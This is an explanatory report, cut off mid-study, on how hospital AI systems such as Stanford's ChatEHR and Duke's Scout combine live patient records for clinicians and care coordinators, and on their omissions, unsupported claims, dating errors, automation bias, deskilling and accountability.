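# Accountability and deskilling when AI systems give clinicians and care coordinators integrated live patient data

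## How AI systems assemble a live picture of the patient, and who uses it

Integrated live patient data are one patient's records from many sources, which software combines and keeps current up to the moment a user opens them. Most of the data come from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital store of notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. In 2025 and 2026, several large hospital systems connected their EHRs to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to instructions. A doctor at one of these hospitals can type a question about a patient and usually get a written answer within a minute. The summary, answer, list or alert on the screen is the system-presented context, and users often work from it instead of the full record.

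If that picture is wrong and the patient is harmed, somebody has to answer for the decision. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its moral, professional or legal consequences. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate for harm. A nurse who sends a patient to the wrong ward may have to explain it to her manager even if no court would make her pay compensation. Her hospital may have to pay even if its managers never knew about the transfer. Another concern is deskilling, in which clinicians who stop searching records themselves may gradually lose the ability to do it well.

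Suppose a man with chronic kidney disease comes to a university hospital because he may need a transplant. His local clinic holds ten years of blood tests. A second hospital treated his heart attack, and a third gave him a blood transfusion after a car accident eight years ago. His kidney specialist and his transplant coordinator need different parts of this history. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces lists of what each would look for. Senior physicians at Duke Health in North Carolina wrote the lists for a test of Scout, the hospital's own AI system. At a follow-up visit, the specialist wants to know how kidney function and blood pressure have changed, whether the patient is losing more protein in his urine, whether he has been in hospital, and whether anyone has started or stopped a drug that matters for the kidneys. The coordinator,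 who is preparing a meeting about transplant candidates, needs the date dialysis began, the dates of the latest heart scan, stress test and CT scan, the cancer screening results, and the main points of the notes from the social worker, psychologist, dietitian and finance staff. She also needs a record of every past transfusion or transplant, because these can prime the immune system to attack a donor kidney.

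A care coordinator is a nurse, social worker or case manager who arranges transfers, discharge, referrals and follow-up, usually without authority to diagnose or prescribe. If the transfusion is missing from her list, she has no obvious reason to look for it, and the meeting goes ahead without it.

Collecting all this by hand is slow. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that emergency physicians at one Brussels university hospital spend an average of 20 minutes per patient on it. A cardiologist at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia said that before a new visit a nurse would need half an hour to pull the relevant information, and he would then still click through three or four tabs himself (Otto, *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data*, 2026). The time is spent finding the right page, since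 the outside records are often already within reach. Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, told the trade press that organisations using its software exchanged 9 billion records in a year (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026).

### From the record to the screen

The systems at Stanford, Duke and Brussels are engineered differently but follow roughly the same steps, and part of the patient's record can be lost at nearly every step.

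Assembling a live picture of a patient starts with choosing which records to include. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's system. A doctor who opens ChatEHR inside a patient's chart first sees a menu of data sources and a time range, then a chat window. In the first three months after launch, over half of all sessions drew on records from outside organisations, and a third used every available type of data. Outside records can decide a case, as they did for one pilot user who was working on a lymph node biopsy that almost 70 laboratory stains had identified only as a cancer of uncertain type. ChatEHR brought up another institution's diagnosis of a form of squamous cell carcinoma, and the team then showed the case to skin pathologists and reached a definite answer. This is a single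 anecdote from an enthusiastic user, but it illustrates what these systems are meant to do.

Scout offers similar choices, and at Duke cost became a factor in setting the time range. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median model fee was $1.51 for a task over a patient's whole history and $0.13 for one over a 30-day window. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the one-click option for the full history, which had accounted for 31.7% of tasks in May, and replaced it with a two-year window. Users can still search the full history by entering the dates by hand, but the coordinator would have to think of doing this to find the man's transfusion from eight years ago.

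Next the software fetches the records, and its method determines whether the data are live. Stanford's engineers began with a reporting database that the EHR updates once a night, so it would not include a potassium result from this morning, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). They tried adding a stream of real-time messages, found the two sources hard to reconcile, and settled on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a vendor-neutral standard that lets software request pieces of the record directly. Fetching also causes much of the delay. Most ChatEHR replies arrive within 20 seconds, but for complex patients, gathering the record takes over 95% of the response time. Scout's median response time over 11 months was 39.9 seconds, and one task in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

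The record then has to fit into the LLM's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A full patient timeline at Stanford can run to 20 million tokens. ChatEHR picks a model based on the size of the record. If the record is still too big, ChatEHR splits it into chunks, runs the request on all of them in parallel and combines the results.

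The Brussels hospital instead sets fixed limits on what its software includes. The software always includes the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, with the recording date for each clinical item. It then adds at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. From other providers it keeps only discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports, and only the ten most recent of those. Griot and colleagues justify this restriction by assuming that a discharge letter contains whatever a clinician needs to understand the patient's history.

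Scout relies on search. An orchestrator, itself an LLM, breaks the request into steps and calls smaller programs that each handle one kind of data, such as laboratory values or passages in notes. If the user asks how a drug has affected a patient's blood results, the system can first find when a doctor ordered the drug and then pull the results from the relevant weeks.

An advantage of the cruder Brussels method is that users can know what it leaves out. Only the ten newest outside letters reach the model, so anyone who knows the rule can go and read the older ones. A search like Scout's can miss different documents depending on the wording of the question and how the search went that time, so a user cannot tell in advance which document to check. But Scout can find an old note that a fixed cut-off would always exclude.

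The model then writes its answer under standing instructions from the developers. ChatEHR's model is instructed to use only the selected patient's notes and not to fill gaps from general medical knowledge. It should tell the user if the information is absent or might lie outside the selected time range. Stanford chose this wording from three candidates after a physician scored 150 trial responses based on ten patients' records. Developers have also made different choices about whether a system gives advice as well as information. Duke designed Scout not to diagnose or recommend treatment, whereas Penn's Chart Hero can, on request, suggest possible courses of action for a doctor to review.

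The last step attaches the sources. In Scout, every piece of data keeps its identifying number throughout, so each claim in the answer can carry a citation. Clicking the citation opens an "evidence card" with the original note or data point. Chart Hero has the same kind of one-click link. ChatEHR did not yet have automatic citations when Shah and colleagues wrote their report, so users had to find the source in the chart themselves, but the team planned to add them. Citations depend on the earlier steps working. During testing in May 2026, Duke's developers found that a search program could, on rare occasions, fail partway through a task and leave Scout with no evidence when it produced the answer. They moved the evidence check to just before the answer and added two automatic tests for the fault.

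### Answers, automations and risk scores

The chat window is the most visible use of these systems, and its results are the simplest to judge because the user chooses the patient, asks the question and can compare the answer with the chart. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consist of a single question and reply.

An automation applies one fixed instruction to many patients, on a schedule or when an event triggers it. By August 2026, automated requests made up 60% of ChatEHR's use, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a page that the system's developers maintain. Stanford runs seven automations. One looks for surgical wound infections, and another looks for patients who could move to a lower-acuity site. A third searches 600 charts for the 10 to 40 patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care. Stanford estimates that this saves staff 18 to 20 hours of reading a day. With an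 automation, the clinician does not write the question and sees only the patients the software selected. Reviewers agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions on which they gave feedback, but they give no feedback on patients the software passed over, so the figure does not show how many suitable patients it missed.

The hours saved are also less certain than the hospitals' figures suggest. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes an automation in radiation oncology that summarises patients' records and proposes clinical trials for them. Its users estimated that it saved them about 560 minutes a day in total, but individual estimates varied widely, and users who thought they were saving time did not always spend less time reading charts.

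A risk score condenses the record into a number, which software can recalculate as new data arrive. When the number crosses a threshold, staff get an alert or the patient goes on a list. Duly Health and Care, an American medical group, predicts each patient's risk of a hospital admission within six months and directs its nurse care managers to the top 8%. AJMC's *Accountable Care Leaders Spotlight Next Phase of AI at NAACOS 2026 Spring* (2026) reports Duly's claim that acute admissions fell by 40% among patients who enrolled. The report mentions no comparison group, and patients selected when their risk is high tend to do better afterwards anyway, so the true effect could be much smaller. A score also gives a nurse care manager no statement to check against the chart, and unless the system displays its reasons, she cannot see why a patient ranks high.

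### Adoption and time saved

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 eligible users on 9 September 2025, after a pilot that grew from 15 people to 150. It asked users to watch a training video first. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and users ran 23,000 sessions. Summaries were the most common request, at 30.3% of queries, and they contained some claims that were missing from the record or contradicted by it. By July 2026, Shah Lab counted more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions.

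Duke gave Scout to trial participants and selected groups from September 2025 and put it through a security review in early 2026. On 9 July 2026 it opened Scout to 8,306 accounts and required each user to take an 11-minute course first. In the next 29 days, 1,768 people used it for the first time. Over 11 months, Yeh and colleagues counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users on the records of 37,002 patients. Of those tasks, 92.5% served direct patient care, and 40.4% were requests for a summary or synthesis. The most active fifth of users accounted for 59% of tasks. Of the early users whom the team could follow for six months, just under half were still active in the sixth.

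People use these systems because they believe the systems save time, and a randomised trial supports that belief for Scout. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 staff in seven specialties and gave each ten patients' charts and a form to fill in, such as the transplant coordinator's list described above. Each participant did five charts with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order, so everyone served as their own comparison (a crossover design). Participants timed their work with a stopwatch, stopping it when they would have been comfortable passing the result on for further action, so the times include any checking they chose to do. A senior physician then graded the completed forms from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing who had filled them in or how.

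The average time (geometric mean) fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03 with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). Work with Scout was noninferior on all three quality measures, meaning that the average grade on each could not plausibly be more than half a point lower. Accuracy was an estimated 0.20 points higher with Scout, with an interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.61 higher. Completeness was an estimated 0.84 points higher.

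Participants also found the work less demanding with Scout. They rated their own performance slightly lower than without it, but the graders found no such drop. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find the facts themselves become familiar with the material and feel surer of it, and that Scout users may feel less ownership of the result.

This is good evidence that Scout speeds up filling in forms without a visible loss of average quality, but weaker evidence about safety. The trial included only twenty people, the institute that built Scout ran it, and the only grader in each specialty was the physician who had set the task. An average over 200 forms could easily hide a rare, serious mistake, and the trial did not track patient outcomes.

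The measured saving of just over three and a half minutes per task is also smaller than other estimates. Scout users who answered a survey in May 2026 reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient. Stanford values the time saved by ChatEHR's chat window at about $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 daily users each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question, a saving that nobody timed. The Duke team argues that its trial tasks were short by design and that longer ones, such as filling in a large registry form, would save more time. That seems likely, but the team has not yet measured it.

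### Who has access

Both system-wide launches were for physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose and prescribe. Neither launch included registered nurses or coordinators outside those two groups. Some took part in other ways. Stanford interviewed case managers and nurses during its pilot, and all six participants who prepared transplant cases in the Scout trial belonged to a staff category that covered transplant coordinators.

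Penn Medicine's Chart Hero was still a test project in January 2026, with just over 50 users, according to its *Chart Hero* page. Epic's built-in tools are more widely used, with more than 300 health systems using its AI summaries for clinicians and nurses by August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported. Epic said its chart-summary feature was used over 16 million times a month early that year. Its software also flags findings in radiology reports that care coordinators need to follow up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*. There is still little independent evidence on these tools. A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, registered as *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive Task Load*, will compare physicians' workload with and without the outpatient version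 of Epic's summary tool. Since September 2026, hospitals that do not want to build their own tool have also been able to connect Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026).

The nurses who did get access to Scout used it differently from the doctors. Duke's records show 148 registered nurses, all of whom gained access through the trial or the limited launch before July 2026. They averaged 36.1 tasks each, compared with 28.3 for attending physicians. Half of the attending physicians' tasks asked for a summary. The nurses most often asked for an evaluation, which made up 43.4% of their tasks, compared with 14.7% for all users. Yeh and colleagues classify a request as an evaluation if it asks the software to use the record to work out a score, a patient's eligibility for a programme,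 a risk, a gap in care, or a recommendation. The nurses had the least formal authority to make a clinical judgment, but they most often asked the software for something close to one. These nurses were volunteers, however, and may not resemble their colleagues.

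## What the assembled picture gets wrong or leaves out

When a nurse asks Scout whether a patient qualifies for a programme, the answer is based on the facts that reached the model. Some facts never reach it because nobody wrote them down or the software did not fetch them. The model can also leave out facts it received or write things the record does not support. Users can spot some of these faults from the screen, but to find the rest they would have to read the chart themselves, which they were hoping to avoid.

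### Facts that never reach the model

Software cannot retrieve a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose the man with kidney disease tells a ward nurse that he stopped taking one of his drugs a month ago, and she has no time to write it down. Every summary of his record will still list the drug. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by emergency physicians with summaries that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from the notes. Unrecorded facts were a problem for this comparison too, because the physicians had examined and questioned their patients and could know things that were not in the notes.

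Records can also be false. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that physicians at a Chinese hospital made in their own notes, including charting blood pressure drugs that the patient had not received. A doctor at the bedside may discover a missing or false entry by talking to the patient, but a coordinator who arranges a transfer by phone probably will not.

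Other facts are in the EHR but have not yet reached the summary. In April 2025, a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, tested Epic's tool for drafting part of a discharge summary. The tool received the patient's problem list and clinical notes, but it received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if someone had mentioned them in a note (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*). A potassium result from this morning would therefore be missing from the draft until a doctor wrote about it.

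Users are more likely to notice stale data if the screen shows dates. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) asked clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, to rate summaries of the symptoms, medications and other data that cancer patients had entered in an app. Outdated information drew some of the lowest ratings, and the team, which works for the app's maker, traced this to summaries that did not show what period they covered. Raters also complained of dosing errors, but in those cases the model had never received the medication data they expected. So even people who compared the summary with the patient's data could mistake missing input for an error by the model.

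In both ChatEHR and Scout, the user decides whether to include records from other hospitals. Users can check which boxes they ticked, but it is harder for them to know which records each box covers. Shah and colleagues report that when Stanford added outside records to ChatEHR, users immediately expected scanned documents as well. If the man's transfusion is recorded only on a scanned page from the third hospital, the coordinator could tick every box and still not get that page.

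Time windows are easier to notice because the user picks one. A coordinator who asks ChatEHR about transfusions should also get its warning that missing information may lie outside the selected dates. If she asks for a general summary, it may leave out transfusions, with no unanswered question to alert her to the gap.

Token limits used to cut off far more of a patient's record than they do now. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Epic's chart-summary tool at UC San Diego Health in August and September 2024. Ten physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried it on recent patients' records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. The physicians raised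 technical limits of this kind 27 times in their comments, and one complained that the summary covered only two notes. They had selected the notes themselves, so they were well placed to notice missing ones. Newer models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the San Diego error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Evidence that the software fails to find

A larger context window does not guarantee that a model will use what is in it. In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions, drawn from the records of 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. They gave 17 smaller, cheaper language models each question with different material: only the relevant facts, the records from the day of the decision, or the patient's full record up to that day.

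All 17 models were less accurate with the full record than with the bare facts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. The average record was about 31,000 tokens, well within every model's context limit, so in most cases the models failed to use evidence they had been given. Accuracy dropped further as the records got longer. Larger models may well do better, but Stanford's longest records are hundreds of times as long as these.

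Searching the record step by step, as Scout does, raised the average score of three Qwen models to 64.2%, from 59.6% when they read everything. A method that used fewer resources, fetching passages once and favouring recent ones, did about as well overall as reading everything. On questions whose evidence was spread across the pregnancy, it scored 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the same method without the preference for recent records. The difference is small, but favouring recent records can hide older evidence, such as an eight-year-old transfusion.

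Searches can also fail partway through. Until Duke's developers fixed the fault in May 2026, Scout checked for evidence only once, at the end of a search program's turn, and could miss such a failure. Yeh and colleagues write that this could in principle have led to an unsupported answer, but they report no patient whose answer was affected.

If a search misses one note out of many, the answer will still have a citation for everything in it, so the user has no reason to suspect a gap. An answer without citations would at least look odd to an experienced user.

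### What the model leaves out

A model can leave out an important fact even when it appears in the notes the model was given. In San Diego, one physician wrote that a summary should have mentioned a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, because one of the summarised notes included it. Two reviewers sorted the physicians' comments and counted 71 positive ones, 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or errors. Kahl and colleagues think part of the problem was that Epic used the same instructions everywhere, because an emergency physician and a primary care doctor look for different things in a chart.

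Omissions do not always outnumber false statements by nine to one. An earlier evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), found omissions in 47% of them and hallucinations in 42%. In their own work at Stanford, Lin, Welch and colleagues tried to find omissions automatically.

To do that, they first had to define what a summary ought to contain. They treat an omission as a sentence in the source notes that is highly salient, meaning that a clinician would probably have put its content in the summary, and that the AI summary does not cover. In symbols:

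O(B) = TopK(S; sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : cov(s, B) = 0}

S is the set of all sentences in the notes from a hospital stay, B is the AI summary, and O(B) is the set of possible omissions. The function sal estimates the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content. TopK keeps the K sentences with the highest probabilities, and the team set K at 100. The function cov is 2 if the summary states the same fact as sentence s, 1 if it reflects the fact indirectly, and 0 if the fact is absent. The symbol ∩ means that a sentence must both be among the top 100 and have a coverage of 0.

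OmitEHR learned what is salient from physicians' past choices. For 5,000 internal medicine stays, an LLM labeled which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes had appeared in the physician's own account of the stay. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels for new patients.

For the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 stays. OmitEHR and a rival method, in which an LLM judged the importance of every sentence, each listed ten likely omissions per summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the omissions without knowing which method had produced each one. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR's list, compared with 3.3 from the LLM's. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 from OmitEHR's list and 0.7 from the LLM's. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

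The clinicians saw only ten candidates from each method, so a summary could have many more omissions than these figures show. The clinicians may also have been too ready to accept candidates, and the study cannot rule this out because it included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover. They disagreed with each other on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, which suggests that importance is partly a matter of judgement.

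Which omissions matter also depends on the reader's job. OmitEHR learned from physicians' accounts of hospital stays, so it is likely to give a low rank to information that physicians usually leave out of those accounts. That could include the finance notes and records of old transfusions that a transplant coordinator needs. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting the model to the user's role and question as a next step.

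Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A user who doubts a sentence in one of Scout's answers can check its citation, but to find a missing fact, the user must read the record, decide what matters, and then see whether the summary covers it. Lin and colleagues did not ask their clinicians to do this even for 25 stays, because reading about 580 sentences per stay was beyond the study's budget.

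### Claims that the record does not support

Shah and colleagues at Stanford checked 719 ChatEHR summaries from September to December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which have no basis in the record (a procedure that nobody documented, for example), and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradict it (a laboratory value of 5.0 when the record has 3.5). About half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so a minority with many errors pulled up the average.

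The team made this count with software that split each summary into short passages, fetched up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record for each one, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the record supported the facts in the summary. A true statement could count as a hallucination if the software failed to fetch the right passage. Gemini could also have missed real errors, and the method does not look for omissions. Staff reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, an action credited to the wrong person, or a misread plan of care, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

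By a rough calculation, ChatEHR's chat summaries contain about 210 unsupported claims a day. About 100 people use the chat window daily and ask about three questions each, and some 30% of these 300 queries ask for a summary. That makes about 90 summaries a day, at 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

Most of the 210 claims may be harmless, such as naming the wrong author for a note that nobody will act on, but there is no figure to confirm this. The automatic checker graded the harm each summary could do, from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but Shah and colleagues do not report the grades. If one in a hundred of the claims could affect treatment, that would be about two a day.

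Sometimes the error is a single word. In San Diego, the summary listed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as moderate, but the cardiology note described it as severe. (The paper's discussion reverses the two words, but the physician's quoted comment is clear.) Doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve and usually just monitor a moderately narrowed one. The physician caught the mistake by looking at the cardiology note.

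Mistakes in arithmetic can be harder to see. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a Scout task for discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. For example, it might turn a note that a doctor had raised a dose from 20 mg to 40 mg into a dose of 60 mg. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. A citation would have led the reader to the right note, but the reader would still have had to work out the dose again.

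Duke caught the defect before clinical use, and no wrong dose entered a patient's chart. The developers instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. They added this instruction to that task first and later extended it to all Scout users.

Fabrication seems to be rarer in Scout. Yeh and colleagues report that reviewers in the randomised trial checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found none fabricated. With that sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, treating the claims as independent). A low fabrication rate would not rule out a wrongly added dose, which is a misreading of real notes.

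### Old findings shown as new

Systems that combine years of records can also misdate accurate information. Golchini and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the one-sentence summary that typically opens an emergency physician's note, using records from the patient's previous hospital stay. At first they gave it no examples, and the model presented chronic conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. A chronic finding that looks new could lead to needless tests, and an old normal result that looks current could falsely reassure a doctor.

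The team then added three similar cases, each with a physician's summary, to every request. Time-related errors became much rarer but did not disappear. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these errors, but Shah and colleagues still list handling time among ChatEHR's unsolved technical problems.

A large part of the transplant coordinator's job is showing that a patient's heart scan, stress test and cancer screening are recent enough. If a summary gives a three-year-old heart scan last month's date, nothing in the summary will look wrong. She would have to open the scan report to find the error, and she is more likely to do that if the summary links to it.

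### How physicians' own summaries compare

Physicians also omit things and make mistakes, so it is unfair to judge these systems against a perfect summary. Three studies from 2026 compared AI summaries or notes with ones physicians had written for the same patients, and the graders did not know which were which.

The models did fairly well on accuracy. Golchini and colleagues had 21 emergency physicians grade 99 pairs of one-sentence summaries, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.40 for those written by physicians. In Groningen, eight clinicians graded 292 pairs of discharge summaries and rated the two versions about equally correct. For 256 patients with acute poisoning, Zhu and colleagues compared senior physicians' first ward-round notes with versions by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each set had roughly one fabrication for every four notes. Other inaccuracies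 were somewhat more common in the models' notes (0.62 and 0.68 per note, compared with 0.42 for physicians).

The results on completeness conflict. GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries scored higher than the physicians' (3.69 compared with 3.25), but its discharge summaries in Groningen scored lower, with a median of 4.5 compared with 5.0. Twenty of the model's 292 discharge summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those left out the clinical course, and nearly half left out the management plan, which a coordinator needs to arrange follow-up. In the poisoning notes, physicians averaged 0.68 omissions, compared with 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek.

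The studies probably disagree partly because their graders had different information. Golchini and colleagues' graders saw only the notes available to the model, so anything a physician had learned at the bedside looked unsupported. This favours the model, and the team treats its result as a likely upper limit on the model's advantage. The Groningen graders reported no hallucinations, but they saw the summaries without the full record and could easily have missed a plausible one. Zhu and colleagues' graders had each patient's earlier notes and counted individual errors, so their study is the most informative of the three about omissions.

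The poisoning study also suggests that notes can get high overall grades despite missing facts. DeepSeek's notes had the best average quality score, 24.14 out of 25 compared with 23.86 for the physicians' notes, but more than twice as many omissions. The graders judged that eight of DeepSeek's 256 notes could have led to permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians'. These numbers are small, and the physicians also made nontrivial errors, including writing milligrams as grams or the reverse and copying a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart).

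None of the three studies tested clinicians checking and correcting the model's draft, which is how hospitals expect staff to use these tools.

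## Why people over-rely on what the system shows

Hospitals depend on staff to check AI summaries against the chart. Sometimes this works, as when the San Diego physician opened the cardiology note and found that the summary had understated a patient's valve disease. But people tend not to check independently, so they follow an automated output or miss what it did not flag. Researchers described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation before they documented it in medicine.

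Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have known that. The transplant coordinator over-relied on the summary if she could have opened the scanned page that records the transfusion but didn't. If her account gave her no access to that page, she did not over-rely on the summary, because it was her only source.

### Acting on a wrong output, and missing what is absent

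In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. One is the commission error, in which the user adopts a wrong output. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

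In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The coordinator makes this error if the summary lists no transfusion and she concludes that the man never had one.

Omission errors may be the greater danger, because AI advice often fails by leaving something out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools on the kind of questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. But a common measure of automation bias counts only commission errors, in which a person abandons a right answer for the system's wrong one, so it misses any fact that neither the person nor the system mentioned.

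### Why people stop checking

Checking takes up the time the tool was supposed to save. In the Scout trial, the average task took about 3.6 minutes less with the software. In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. These are different tasks, but a Scout user who added 4.5 minutes of checking to each Scout task would be slower than a colleague working from the chart alone. Attention is also limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention between competing demands.

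Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects reliance on AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved average performance, but the experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to rely more on the AI.

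People can also rely on an output partially, by moving their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their initial estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own initial one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. A nurse care manager who sees a patient's risk score before forming her own view has no initial estimate, so the score may influence her more.

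People may also check fluent text less carefully. A doctor's hurried note often looks hurried, but an LLM's errors read as smoothly as the rest of its text. This explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence is a 2023 study, cited by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

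A long run of correct outputs gives people good reason to trust a system, and so to check it less. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment had no comparison group without the ten correct suggestions, so it cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the fall in accuracy.

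In hospitals, the run of harmless outputs may be much longer than ten. If ChatEHR's summaries contain about two claims a day that could affect treatment, as supposed earlier, each of its roughly 100 daily users would see one about every 50 days. Someone who checked every summary would find nothing important for weeks and might naturally stop checking.

### Silent alerts and ignored alerts

People may over-rely on a system when it shows no warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, that responds to a clinician's notes with a red, yellow or green light. Red means that the clinician should review the case, yellow is advice, and green means that no action is needed. A clinician could easily read green as confirmation that the plan is safe, when it may mean only that the software detected no problem in the notes.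 The study of the tool was designed to measure other things, so it is an inference that clinicians read green this way.

People trust the absence of an alert because the patient usually turns out to be fine. About 2% of patients admitted to American hospitals deteriorate, meaning that they suddenly become much sicker. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate, and an alert fires for 15 of them and for 100 others who will be fine. Only five of the 885 patients without an alert will deteriorate, so a nurse who assumes those patients are safe will be right more than 99% of the time. But the nurse will miss a quarter of the patients who deteriorate.

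The same numbers explain alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many false alarms begin to ignore alerts, including true ones. Only 15 of the 115 alerts, or 13%, were for patients who were deteriorating. Raising the threshold will spare the nurses some false alarms but leave more deteriorating patients without an alert, while lowering it will add to the alerts that nurses ignore.

A hospital needs to know how often its own alert misses patients, but there is little published evidence on this. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a recent review that found 14 AI deterioration systems in use. Twelve had analyses of past data, but only one had a report of its accuracy after it went live. Results from past data can overstate how well a system works in practice. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review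 of AI in nursing, notes that commercial sepsis prediction models performed substantially worse across real hospitals than in development. It also reports that accurate tools brought no benefit if they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Developers attach citations so that users can check an answer quickly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that citations can also cause people to abandon a correct answer. The researchers built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with links to the passages it used.

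Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The invitation to take part had not mentioned that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

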